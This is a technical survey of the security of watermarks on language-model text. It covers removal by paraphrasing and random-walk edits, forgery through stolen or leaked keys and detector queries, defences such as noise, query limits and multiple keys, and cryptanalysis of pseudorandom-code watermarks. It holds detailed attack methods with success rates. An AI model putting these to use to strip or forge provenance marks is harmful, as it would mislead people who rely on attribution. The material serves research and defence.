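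### What extra access gains an attacker

A paraphraser needs only the text, while other attacks also use the original prompt, the token probabilities of the watermarked model, or preferences learned from earlier responses. In the MarkSec benchmark, Li and colleagues recorded what each attack required and compared attacks in two separate groups, those that only had to remove the mark and those that first had to learn it. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1 per cent and reported how often an attack both removed the watermark and left text that passed an automatic quality check.

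In tests of SynthID-Text on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking a language model to rewrite the text removed the watermark from 81 to 97 per cent of the texts in which the detector had found it. Between 76 and 85 per cent of all texts both lost a detectable watermark and passed the quality check. Another attack, which needed more access because it read the watermarked model's token probabilities, removed the mark more often, from 91 to 100 per cent of detected texts, but damaged them so much that only 22 to 38 per cent of all texts met both conditions.

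Learning the watermark before rewriting also gained little. Li and colleagues tested five methods that do this on green-list watermarks, in four settings. The best method beat ordinary paraphrasing by 13 and 3 percentage points in two settings and fell behind it by 3 and 2 points in the other two. The other four methods always did worse than paraphrasing. The ETH experiments found large gains from learning, but there the paraphraser alone had removed only 2 and 26 per cent of the older watermarks, which left far more room for improvement. In MarkSec, DIPPER alone had a success rate of 59 to 80 per cent.

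These numbers depend on an automatic judge, since no independent human readers assessed the texts. They also depend on how often the detector found the watermark before the attack. With prompts from another dataset, it found SynthID-Text in only 113 of 200 texts. Rewriting removed the watermark from 112 of those, but the success rate over all 200 texts was 52 per cent. A low success rate can therefore mean that the watermark was weak from the start.

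### An argument that no watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no design can prevent removal altogether, though better designs might make rewriting harder. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the text significantly worse. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, so a student with a watermarked essay needs only some essay on the topic that would get the same grade.

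The theorem assumes that the attacker has a function *Q*(*x*, *y*) that scores the quality of a response *y* to a prompt *x* between 0 and 1, and a way to make small random changes to a response. Each change must have at least some fixed probability ε_pert of keeping the quality as high as before, and a series of such changes must be able to lead from any good response to any other without passing through a bad one.

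The attacker starts with the watermarked response and proposes a small change. If the judge finds the result at least as good as the original response, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good responses. After enough steps, the current text no longer depends on the response that the provider's model wrote, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on how it began. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time, *t*.

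The key influenced only the starting point of the walk, so the final text is practically independent of the key. A sound detector must almost never flag such a text, so the attacker's final text will almost always pass. A provider could not make the detector catch these texts without also making it flag human writing.

With ε_pos as the false positive rate, Zhang and colleagues show that the attack succeeds with a probability of about

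(1 − ε_pos)/2

after a number of proposed changes proportional to *t*/ε_pert. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, this is 45 per cent. The factor of one half appears because this version of the theorem requires the good responses to be connected only from roughly the median quality upwards, and a watermarked response may fall below that level. If the connections extend to nearly all responses, the probability approaches 1 − ε_pos, which is the most any attacker without the key could hope for.

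The proof covers every scheme with a secret key, even if the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. Its assumptions can fail when a prompt has only one good answer, because the attacker then has no other good answer to move to. But such an answer has no entropy, so it cannot carry a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three watermarks on Llama2-7B, usually in texts of 200 tokens. A small model replaced short passages, and two other models checked the quality. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, while the average p-value for Kuditipudi and colleagues' secret list rose from below 0.0002 to 0.31. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. When the small model wrote whole texts on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. A model far too weak to write the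 text could therefore still help to remove its watermark.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The demonstration shows that gradual changes can remove a watermark, but it doesn't show that the walk mixed, meaning that it reached a point where the starting text no longer mattered. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested for mixing in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one step by step, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. But the models they used could identify the origin in all 4,555 tests, even after 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document.

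They also doubt that small edits can always lead from one good text to another. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be good answers. Getting from one to the other in small steps probably means passing through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. The good responses may therefore form separate groups. Larger edits could jump between them but are less likely to preserve quality.

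The judge of quality was unreliable too. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of altered texts with their originals and used them to test automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, scored about 77 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues had argued that judging a text should be no harder than writing it and would become easier as models improved. The 2025 result from Harel-Canada and colleagues contradicts the first claim for the models of that time, but cannot settle whether judging will become easier as models improve.

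Across three watermarks and seven kinds of edit, the walks removed the mark in 26 per cent of cases on average. The success rate fell to about 10 per cent after human readers excluded the texts that had become worse. This average understates the danger because it includes kinds of edit that hardly ever work, which an attacker would avoid. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting of texts marked with SIR still succeeded 49 per cent of the time after the human review. The highest rate for green lists was 23 per cent. The review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and edit.

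These experiments are good evidence that the theorem doesn't describe a practical attack on today's texts, at least within a few hundred steps. They are weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a watermark can disappear long before a text loses all resemblance to its source. A close paraphrase is still recognizable because it tells the same story in the same order, but it may keep few of the original seed contexts. This is why a single pass of ordinary rewriting did so well in MarkSec, although MarkSec's automatic check was also more lenient than asking people whether the new text was at least as good as the old one.

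### Why watermarks can still be provably robust

Codes that tolerate errors make it possible to prove that some watermarks survive a certain number of edits. These proofs don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem puts no limit on how far the attacker may move from the original. For example, a scheme that guarantees detection after changes to at most 10 per cent of a 200-token response protects every text within 20 substitutions of that response. Each step of the random walk may change only a few tokens, but the limit applies to the total difference from the original response, which soon exceeds 20 substitutions.

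Unigram's designers proved that it withstands a bounded number of edits, but the random walk reduced its average z-score to 1.5 by making more edits than the proof allows. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of protection weak watermarking. They consider it useful against people who make little effort to remove the mark, or for keeping a model's output out of training data.

A provider that also wants unforgeability should not try to detect the text at the end of the walk. An essay that shares only its topic and grade with the watermarked original is far from anything the model wrote, so attributing it to the model would be a mistake under the definition by Lin and colleagues.

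## Detectors, multiple keys and leaked keys

A watermark is useful only if somebody can check for it. The provider can let other people check by giving them the key or by telling them whether particular texts are watermarked, and attackers can exploit both.

### One secret for writing and checking

The detectors for green lists, Aaronson's rule, secret lists and SynthID-Text all recompute the random-looking numbers used to choose the words, so they need the same secret key as the software that wrote the text. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes this requirement in its definition of a watermark, where the model and the detector take the same key as input. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark the same way, and notes that companies selling AI-detection software have to look for telltale phrasing because they don't have its key.

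Suppose a provider gives its watermark key to a school that wants to check essays. Anyone there who can read the key can work out which tokens are green after any context. They could then forge watermarked text with an open model, as in watermark stealing, but without first learning from examples which tokens the watermark favors.

Message authentication codes, which two parties compute with a shared key, have the same limitation. Each party can check that a message came from the other, but neither can prove this to a third party, because both could have produced the code. Some newer watermarks avoid the problem by using a separate public key for checking. A provider that uses a shared key should give it only to people it would trust to produce text with its watermark.

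### What follows from a leak

Someone with a leaked key can forge as much watermarked text as they like. These forgeries would probably be harder to expose than those made by watermark stealing, because the forger also knows which words the watermark favors after rare phrases. The key also makes it easier to remove the watermark, because its holder can check privately which words still carry it.

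A leaked key also casts doubt on earlier detections. A match is still good evidence if the text is known to predate the leak, for example because a newspaper had already archived it. When nobody can establish when the text was written, a match shows only that it came from the provider's model or from someone with the key. The provider may not know when the key leaked, which weakens even the dated evidence.

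Changing a leaked key protects only new text, because the provider cannot mark text again once people have copied it. If the provider retires the old key, it can no longer recognise genuine text from before the change. If it keeps accepting the old key, forgers can use it to mark new text and claim that the text is old. The provider could accept the old key only for texts that demonstrably existed before the leak, but this wouldn't help with a private document that surfaces years later.

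*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with Google's watermark for images. Marked images have to remain detectable for as long as they circulate, so Gowal and colleagues expect Google to run several versions of the watermark at once. They warn that this takes more computing power, complicates decisions, and may carry weaknesses over from one version to the next.

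A provider can also change keys routinely, before any leak, to limit how much text an attacker can collect under one key. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* that the detector then has to test every text against all past keys, and that nobody knows how many responses a provider can safely generate before changing keys. A provider that changed keys every month would have 60 after five years. If each test wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, the 60 tests together flag about 5.8 per cent of human texts. To bring the total back to one in 1,000, the provider would have to raise the threshold for a 200-token text from 122 green tokens to 130, and would miss more watermarked text.

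Providers publish little about how they handle keys. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from supported models carries the watermark even when customers use Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Software has to apply the key wherever the model generates text, but Anthropic doesn't say on that page whether these partners can read the key, whether each has its own, how Anthropic stores its keys or how often it changes them. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can tightly control the secrets of a watermark it uses internally, but that outside customers of a watermarking service may gain access to them. They don't describe how Google stores or changes its keys.

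### How a detector's answers reveal the pattern

A provider that keeps its key secret can still offer a detection service, but each answer reveals something about which tokens the key makes green. Suppose a 200-token text ends with "The weather today was cold and overcast", and the service reports a z-score. If replacing the last word with "grey" lowers the score by 0.14, "overcast" is green in this context and "grey" is red. If the score stays the same, both words have the same colour.

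Pang and colleagues tested attackers who build a text word by word and use the detector's scores to choose among a few likely candidates. To forge the watermark, the attacker takes the candidates from a model of their own and prefers those that raise the score. To remove it, the attacker takes them from the watermarked model, which in these tests revealed its five most probable tokens at each step, and prefers those that keep the score low. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

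| Watermark | Removal succeeded | Queries per token | Forgery succeeded | Queries per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 2.4 | 98% | 3.0 |
| Unigram | 96% | 2.7 | 98% | 3.0 |
| Secret list | 96% | 1.6 | 85% | 2.9 |

At these rates, forging a 200-token text takes about 600 queries, whereas the stealing attacks used thousands of responses. Results were similar with a longer seed context of four tokens, because the attacker can query the detector on any context and doesn't have to learn rare ones in advance.

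The figures for the secret list are weaker than they look because its detector used a p-value threshold of 0.05, which flags one ordinary text in twenty. The forgery figures also count every text that the detector flagged as watermarked, however badly written. When Pang and colleagues removed the watermark from green-list text, they did measure quality, using perplexity, and it hardly changed.

### Protecting the detector, and the cost to honest users

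As a defence, Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the reported score to hide the effect of any single word. If the noise were fresh each time, an attacker could cancel it by submitting the same text repeatedly and averaging the scores. The detector therefore computes the noise from the text with a pseudorandom function and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise. For green lists on LLaMA-2-7B, the noise cut the forgery success rate from 98 per cent to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2 to 97.2 per cent. Across all the watermarks and models they tested, the forgery success rate fell to about 20 per cent or less.

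The loss of one percentage point understates the risk to someone who might face an accusation. For a 200-token text with a one-token seed context, the noise formula suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1, slightly more than the natural variation in the z-score of human text. With both combined, about one human text in 250 would score above 4, compared with one in 30,000 without the noise. The provider would have to raise the threshold to about 6 to restore the old rate. A person whose text gets an unlucky error cannot correct it by resubmitting the text.

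The noise also does little to prevent removal. An attacker who learns nothing from the scores chooses almost at random among the likely words, which removes much of the watermark anyway. A forger could change several words at once so that their combined effect exceeds the noise, but Pang and colleagues expect this to take many more queries.

A service could instead answer only yes or no. This hides the effect of small changes to most texts, but when a text's score is close to the threshold, changing one word can change the answer. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, whose work Pang and colleagues cite, showed that yes-or-no answers can be enough to decrypt a message. The attacker sends about a million altered versions of it to a server that reveals only whether each is correctly formatted. Honest users would also no longer see how strong the evidence is, since a text that barely passes would get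 the same answer as one that is very unlikely to have passed by chance.

Pang and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of queries and checking users' identities. At 50 queries a day, forging one 200-token text would take about 12 days, but a school couldn't check 600 essays in a week. Without identity checks, an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts. However, these checks exclude people who want to test a text anonymously, such as a journalist's source.

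Finally, the provider could look for unusual patterns in submissions, such as hundreds of texts that differ by only a word. It would then have to keep some record of what people submit, which may include students' essays and unpublished articles. It may also mistake an editor who checks every draft of an article for an attacker. Anthropic currently avoids some of these problems by offering its detector only to approved organisations.

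### A proof for images

Lee and Chang (2026) prove in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that one image watermark resists removal even if the attacker can query the detector. Diffusion models start from a long list of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. The watermark is a pattern in those starting numbers, which the detector can approximately recover from the picture.

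An earlier defence scrambled the numbers with a secret rotation, the same one for every image, to hide which changes would defeat the detector. Its designers proved that no efficient attacker without access to the detector could do better than adding random noise. Lee and Chang broke this defence using a detector that answered only yes or no. They submitted a large batch of noisy versions of marked data and analysed the noise in those the detector rejected to recover a close approximation of the rotation. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this took about 268 million queries and about 23 hours on their own machines. Few services would answer so many queries from one customer, but an attacker could spread them over many accounts, and a single success would expose every image marked with that rotation.

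Their own design adds a second rotation that is new for each image, so what an attacker learns from one image doesn't carry over to the next. They prove that no efficient attacker who sends all queries in one batch can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. The proof assumes the underlying pseudorandom functions and codes are secure.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. Lee and Chang think such an attacker could probably recover the fixed rotation, and they suggest practical measures such as query limits, delays and monitoring. Pang and colleagues' attacks on text also use earlier answers, because each word choice depends on the scores so far. The theorem measures removal by the size of a numerical change to the starting noise, so it doesn't cover someone who rewrites a sentence. It doesn't cover forgery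 either.

### Several keys at once

A provider can make watermark stealing harder by keeping a small pool of keys and drawing one at random for each response. The word "overcast" after "today was cold and" is green in some responses and red in others, so the preferences partly cancel out in the text an attacker collects. Pang and colleagues tested this with the stealing attack by Jovanović and colleagues, which learned from 2.2 million tokens of green-list text. Forgeries passed 91 per cent of the time with one key, 13 per cent with three keys, and almost never with more than seven.

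The same cancellation helps attackers remove the watermark. If an attacker asks the model to continue the same half-sentence many times, the key varies between requests, and the frequencies of the next token approach the model's own probabilities. The attacker can then draw each token from these frequencies to produce text of the model's usual quality with little or no watermark. This succeeded 36 per cent of the time with three keys and more than 97 per cent of the time with more than seven. About 13 requests per token gave good results, or 2,600 for a 200-token text.

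This attack works only if repeated requests use different keys and the model will continue a given text exactly. A provider could prevent it by assigning each user one key for a month, but the user could then collect a month of text under a single key, which is what watermark stealing requires. Limiting requests makes both attacks harder.

Aremu and colleagues also draw one of *r* keys for each response, but their detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. Someone who learns from a mixture of responses tends to reproduce several keys' patterns at once, and the detector treats two or more matches as a sign of forgery. If a forged text matches each key independently with the same probability *p*, the probability of exactly one match is

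*r*·*p*·(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/*r*)^(*r* − 1).

The upper limit is 50 per cent for two keys and 42 per cent for four, however many responses the attacker has collected. Adding more keys never lowers it below about 37 per cent, so the guarantee soon stops improving.

The measured rates were lower. With four keys, the share of attempts that produced harmful text and passed as genuine fell from 64–87 per cent to 15–26 per cent for the stealing attack, and from 74–82 per cent to 1–6 per cent for distillation. The abstract reports a fall from 87 to 1 per cent, which combines the stealing attack's starting figure with distillation's final figure. The exactly-one rule accounted for much of the improvement. In a test with a larger model and four keys, it reduced the share of forgeries that succeeded to 21 per cent, from 51 per cent when any match was enough.

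With three keys and the looser rule, the rate in that test was 61 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent that Pang and colleagues found. Aremu and colleagues used longer texts, a stronger watermark and a threshold that allowed ten times as many false positives, all of which make it easier for a mixed pattern to pass. Three keys alone are therefore not a dependable defence.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can sort the collected responses by key and learn from one group. When the researchers told the attacker which key had produced each training example, forgery rose to 65 per cent. Without this information, attackers who knew the watermarking scheme still reached 62 per cent for Unigram and 45 per cent for SelfHash, both above the 42 per cent limit. These figures are more relevant to a provider that follows Kerckhoffs's rule and assumes attackers know its method.

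The guarantee also assumes that attackers have no access to the detector. If one forgery in five passes, an attacker who can test forgeries needs about five attempts to find one that passes. Without the detector, the attacker has to publish forgeries untested, and those that match several keys may reveal the attack. A leaked key defeats the rule completely, because its holder can write text that matches that key and no other. The rule also doesn't stop someone from changing a few words of a genuine response, because the edited text still matches the original key. In a test by Pang and colleagues, 94 per cent of green-list texts still passed an ordinary detector after GPT-4 changed a few words to make them false.

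Using multiple keys can also cause a detector to misjudge honest users' text. The detector missed up to 3 per cent of genuine responses with four keys and none with one key. A person who assembles a report from several chatbot answers may also produce text that matches two keys. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that a detector flag such text for review rather than report it as a forgery.

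They found that the number of keys made almost no difference to removal. This seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, but the two studies tested different attacks. They paraphrased finished responses, each of which carries only one key's pattern, while Pang and colleagues made repeated requests under different keys. Both findings can hold for the same provider, since choosing keys at random makes the averaging attack possible. That is probably an acceptable risk if forgery is the main concern, because anyone who wants to remove a watermark can usually do so more easily with a single paraphrase.

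## Watermarks whose invisibility rests on a cryptographic assumption

Changing keys and limiting queries make a watermark's biases harder to learn but do not remove them. An undetectable watermark has no bias that an efficient test could find, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. This protection also depends on the length of the text, because a problem that is infeasible to solve for a very long text may be easy for a 300-word answer.

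### Waiting until the text is unpredictable

Christ and colleagues defined undetectability in 2023 and built a watermark that achieves it, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, and they are enough to build a pseudorandom function.

A green list can be detected because seed contexts such as "today was cold and" recur. To avoid this, the scheme by Christ and colleagues begins each response with ordinary random choices and adds up the empirical entropy of the text. Once the total passes a threshold, all of that text becomes the seed context, from which a pseudorandom function computes the numbers used to choose the words that follow. The software repeats this block by block.

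If every choice had 0.97 bits of entropy, like the one between "grey" and "overcast", about 132 choices would produce 128 bits. The model would then have a chance of about 1 in 2^128 of writing the same opening again. The function practically never receives the same input twice, so its outputs look like fresh random numbers however many responses a user collects.

The long seed context also makes the watermark fragile. If someone replaces 5 per cent of the tokens at random, an opening of 132 tokens stays intact only about once in 870 cases.

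The proof therefore guarantees detection only if an unbroken passage with enough entropy survives. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the required amount as (8/ln 2)·λ·√ℓ bits for a passage of length ℓ in binary digits, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, even a passage of uniformly random digits would have to be about 2.2 million digits long, or 128,000 tokens of 17 digits each. A detector might succeed with much less text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

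An editor can also break up the passages without rewriting anything. Christ and Gunn describe a trick in which a user has the model put emojis between its words, then deletes them. Designers can allow for emojis in a regular pattern, but if the emojis appear at random places, Christ and Gunn knew of no way to protect a scheme that computes its numbers from the preceding text. Gloaguen and colleagues added in 2024 that the scheme still lacked experimental validation and that slow generation might make it impractical.

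### Codes that look random

Error-correcting codes make it possible to recover a message after part of it is damaged. The simplest one repeats each bit, so that 010 becomes 000111000, and the reader takes a majority vote in each group of three. But the repetition also makes the pattern obvious. In 2024, Christ and Gunn proposed pseudorandom codes, whose structure only the holder of a key can detect.

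For a watermark, the code needs to encode only one message, in effect "this is a codeword". Its codewords must be pseudorandom, meaning no efficient test can distinguish them from random strings without the key. Its decoder must be robust and sound, like a watermark detector.

Older watermarks contain a weak code of this kind. It starts with ℓ random bits, and a pseudorandom function computes each further bit from the ℓ bits before it. The decoder counts how many bits match the function's output. About half match in a random string, and all match in an intact codeword. Each wrong bit also makes the checks on the next ℓ bits unreliable, so the code works only if errors are much rarer than one in ℓ.

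Like a short seed context, a small ℓ makes the code more robust but easier to notice. Among roughly 2^(ℓ/2) codewords, two are likely to start with the same ℓ bits, and their next bits then match too. This takes about a thousand codewords when ℓ = 20 and about 2^64 when ℓ = 128, but at ℓ = 128 the code tolerates only error rates far below 1 in 128 bits.

### Choosing words with a codeword

To watermark a response, the provider draws a new codeword and uses one of its bits for each binary choice. Let *p* be the model's probability of a 1, and *x* the codeword's bit. In the rule by Christ and Gunn, the software writes a 1 with probability

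2*xp* if *p* ≤ 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) if *p* > 1/2.

In the weather sentence, 1 stands for "grey", which has probability 0.6. If the codeword's bit is 1, the software always writes "grey". If the bit is 0, it writes "grey" with probability 0.2 and "overcast" with probability 0.8. The two bits are equally likely, so "grey" keeps its overall probability of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

The word usually reveals the codeword's bit, but sampling sometimes flips it. Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, give the average chance of this as

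*p*_flip = |*p* − 1/2|.

This is 0.1 for the weather sentence. If one word has a probability of 0.99, it rises to 0.49, and the text then carries almost no information about the codeword. The detector treats the finished text as a damaged codeword, so it doesn't need the prompt. Later edits add to the damage.

The watermark is undetectable if the code is pseudorandom. If someone had an efficient test for watermarked text, they could use it to tell codewords from random strings, by choosing a model's words with the string in question and testing the resulting text. The definition of the code rules this out. The code supplies different random-looking bits for every response, unlike the secret list used by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

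### Hidden parity checks

The main construction by Christ and Gunn uses parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions, say the 5th, 90th and 412th, whose bits must include an even number of ones. The secret key is a list of *r* such sets, each with *t* positions. A matching table of bits, *G*, generates only strings that pass every check. A codeword of length *n* is

*x* = *Gs* ⊕ *e* ⊕ *z*,

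where *s* is a random selection of the table's columns, *e* is random noise that flips some bits, and ⊕ means adding bits without carrying. The fixed random mask *z* is there because some strings, such as one with only zeros, would otherwise pass every check under every key.

The decoder removes the mask and counts how many checks fail. In unrelated text, each check is effectively a coin toss. If noise, sampling and editing together have flipped a share ω of a codeword's bits, a check holds with probability

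1/2 + (1 − 2ω)^*t* / 2.

With ω = 0.1, this is 75.6 per cent for checks of three positions and 52.2 per cent for checks of fourteen. The decoder accepts the text if fewer than (1/2 − *r*^(−1/4))·*r* checks fail.

Small checks survive more errors, but an attacker can find them more easily by trying every set of *t* positions. Christ and Gunn let *t* grow in proportion to log *n*. The search then takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^*n*. They prove that such codes can tolerate any fixed share of wrong bits below one half.

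Missing words are harder to handle because each one shifts everything after it. Christ and Gunn therefore replace each bit of the codeword with a longer block of random bits whose majority matches it. Random bits rarely split evenly, so these blocks still look random, and a few missing bits seldom change the majority. The guarantee then covers random deletions, but it requires much longer codewords and text that doesn't repeat itself too often.

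### Two hard problems

The proof depends on a problem called learning parity with noise. Given a random matrix *G* and a string, an attacker has to tell whether the string is random or has the form *Gs* ⊕ *e*, where *s* is secret and *e* is noise. Linear algebra solves this quickly without the noise, but no one has found an efficient method when the noise flips a constant share of the bits.

In the watermark, however, *G* is not completely random, because it must satisfy the hidden checks. Under the planted XOR assumption, nobody can efficiently detect such a sparse hidden relation. Christ and Gunn prove their code pseudorandom if planted XOR and learning parity with noise both resist every polynomial-time attack. Alternatively, they can use a table with so few columns that the hidden checks leave practically no statistical trace. They then don't need planted XOR, but learning parity with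 noise must resist attacks with running times of up to about 2^√*n*.

Such proofs depend heavily on the choice of parameters. An earlier version of the paper applied the planted XOR assumption to tables whose width grew in proportion to *n*. A CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that a known theorem disproves the assumption for tables that wide. Christ and Gunn had chosen that width only for convenience, and a narrower table restored the result.

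### Attacks on the parity checks

Christ and Gunn proved how security grows with *n* but did not recommend values for *n* or *t*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) were the first to choose specific values, in *Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. For text, they allowed *n* to be up to 2^17 bits, or 4,096 tokens at a generous 32 bits each, and *t* to be between 3 and 14 positions per check. They also had to choose the intended security level, for which they borrowed a rule from an image watermark that uses the same code.

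The key-recovery attack searches *G* for some of the hidden checks. It splits each possible check into two halves and looks for halves that match, which is much faster than trying whole checks. A few checks are enough, because the attacker can test them on many responses and combine the evidence.

The weak-key attack exploits a shortcut in how Christ and Gunn generate keys. The software fills the first 1 per cent of the table's rows at random and computes every other row by adding *t* − 1 of these. With *t* = 3 and *n* = 2^17, there are about 860,000 possible sums for about 130,000 rows, so by the birthday paradox some rows will almost certainly be identical. The codeword's bits at the positions of two identical rows differ only by the mask and the noise, and an attacker can detect this over many responses.

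In the noise-overlay attack, the attacker tries to remove the watermark by working out which bits the noise has already flipped and then flipping only other bits. If the noise has flipped 20 per cent of the bits, flipping a random 20 per cent of all the bits leaves 32 per cent wrong, because some of the new flips undo old ones. If the attacker avoids the bits already flipped, 40 per cent are wrong.

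For *n* = 2^17, Wang and colleagues estimate these costs in bits of security:

| Positions per check | Key recovery | Weak keys | Noise overlay | Intended security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 23 | 72 | 48 |
| 7 | 52 | 43 | 74 | 106 |
| 10 | 73 | 66 | 74 | 148 |
| 14 | 100 | 94 | 73 | 201 |

The paper's headline figure of 2^22 operations, about four million, applies to the smallest checks, and an ordinary laptop could do that almost instantly. Larger checks make the first two attacks much harder but hardly affect the noise overlay, so security for text of this length never exceeds 75 bits. The paper states that all three attacks take less work than the intended security level requires for every choice of *t*, but its figures for the noise overlay with checks of three or four positions contradict this.

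All the figures in the table are for an attacker who has *G* and the mask. Christ and Gunn call these the public key and claim that codewords look random even to someone who has it, so the attacks are a fair test of that claim. But a provider has no reason to publish this key, since anyone who has it can write watermarked text. Wang and colleagues also describe versions of the first two attacks that work without the public key. According to their formula, key recovery then has to try about three billion possible checks when *t* = 3 and about 2^90 when *t* = 7. Keeping *G* secret therefore helps a lot, unless the checks are very small.

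Estimates of the computation needed for weak-key attacks on larger checks also exaggerate the danger to any one provider, because they assume that the attacker can pick a weak key from a large collection. With ten positions per check, only about one key in 2^42 is weak, so a provider that uses a few dozen keys almost certainly has none.

The robustness theorem assumes that errors don't depend on the key, so it doesn't cover the noise overlay, in which the attacker uses *G* to place them. The attack also matters little in practice for text, because a paraphrase usually removes a watermark with almost no effort. The 75-bit ceiling shows a gap in the guarantee, but it doesn't measure how hard the watermark is to remove.

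### Ordinary text has too little entropy

Wang and colleagues also ran what they believe was the first implementation of this text watermark on a real model, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each response had 1,024 tokens, and each check covered three or four positions. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more even as it rises. The original decoder couldn't find the watermark, even with the secret key, at 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or at 1.2. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60 per cent of responses, but the text mixed several languages.

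They therefore tested their attacks at a temperature of 1.8, where the watermark was easier to detect but the text was almost unreadable. With *t* = 3, key recovery detected the watermark 61 per cent of the time and the weak-key attack 100 per cent of the time, both without false alarms. These results confirm that the attacks work on codewords recovered from text, but not that anyone could detect the watermark in text that a provider would publish.

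The decoder's formula explains the failure at normal temperatures. In the experiment, at least 58.7 per cent of the 17,510 checks had to hold. With three positions per check, this is possible only if fewer than about 22 per cent of the bits are wrong. Liu and Sakzad measured how many bits sampling alone would flip in ordinary English text, and found 39 per cent for GPT-2 and 44.5 per cent for Llama-2-7B. At 44.5 per cent, only about 50.07 per cent of the checks would hold, compared with 50 per cent in unrelated text.

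A more lenient decoder would help, but not enough. In unrelated text, the share of satisfied checks varies by chance by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a threshold of 51.2 per cent would limit false positives to about one in 1,000. The decoder could then tolerate about 36 per cent wrong bits, which is still below the error rates of both models. Chatbots are likely to have even higher error rates, since their responses tend to have less entropy.

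Images have much more room for a watermark than text does. In tests on Stable Diffusion with checks of three positions, Wang and colleagues' key recovery attack recognised 93 per cent of watermarked images and their weak-key attack recognised 96 per cent, again without false alarms. The images were of normal quality, so these results are better evidence of a practical weakness than the text experiment, although the attackers again had the public key.

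A provider can easily prevent weak keys by choosing all the secret checks at random first and then computing the table from them. This takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³ instead of *n*², but is needed only once per key. Wang and colleagues' other main remedy is a longer codeword, with more than 2^24 binary digits for 128 bits of security. That is over 500,000 tokens even at 32 digits per token. The longest output limit they considered was 32,768 tokens, and most answers are far shorter.

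### Shuffled codes and a new conjecture

Earlier pseudorandom codes all hide small patterns because errors would destroy large ones, but an attacker can always search for small patterns. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025; presented at STOC 2026) proposes a code whose structure extends over the whole codeword.

The most important version starts with a Reed–Solomon code. The message is a polynomial with *k* coefficients, and the codeword lists its values at *n* points, where each value is one of *q* symbols. When *k* = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Two correct points determine a line, so a decoder can recover the line even when many of the other points are wrong. Two different lines meet at most once, and in general two different codewords agree in at most *k* − 1 positions.

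The provider then uses the secret key to shuffle the codeword's positions and to relabel the symbols, with a separate random relabelling for each position. The shuffle and relabellings stay the same for every response. Finally, the software replaces a fixed share of the symbols with random ones, chosen anew for each response. Someone with the key can undo the relabelling and the shuffle, then run an ordinary decoder on the result.

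The permuted codes conjecture states that, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish any polynomial number of these scrambled codewords from random strings. It applies to linear codes in which any group of symbols, up to some fixed power of *n* in size, is perfectly random on its own. This limit is much larger than the logarithmic size of the patterns in earlier codes. It rules out a search for small patterns, so the code may resist even attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially.

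Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove that the conjecture follows from the older permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers introduced for searching a database without revealing the query. They also prove that, with a small alphabet, codewords are almost perfectly random if their number is proportional to log *n*, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish them from random strings. But an attacker normally sees many more codewords, and this result doesn't cover the large alphabets of the Reed–Solomon version.

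The conjecture fails in general if any part of the scrambling is missing. Without the noise, there is a known attack on Reed–Solomon codes. Without the relabelling, an attacker can find an equation of unusually low degree that many positions satisfy. Without the shuffle, an attacker can add pairs of binary codewords to cancel the relabelling and then run the public decoder. These attacks show that every protection is needed, but they are not evidence that the combination is secure.

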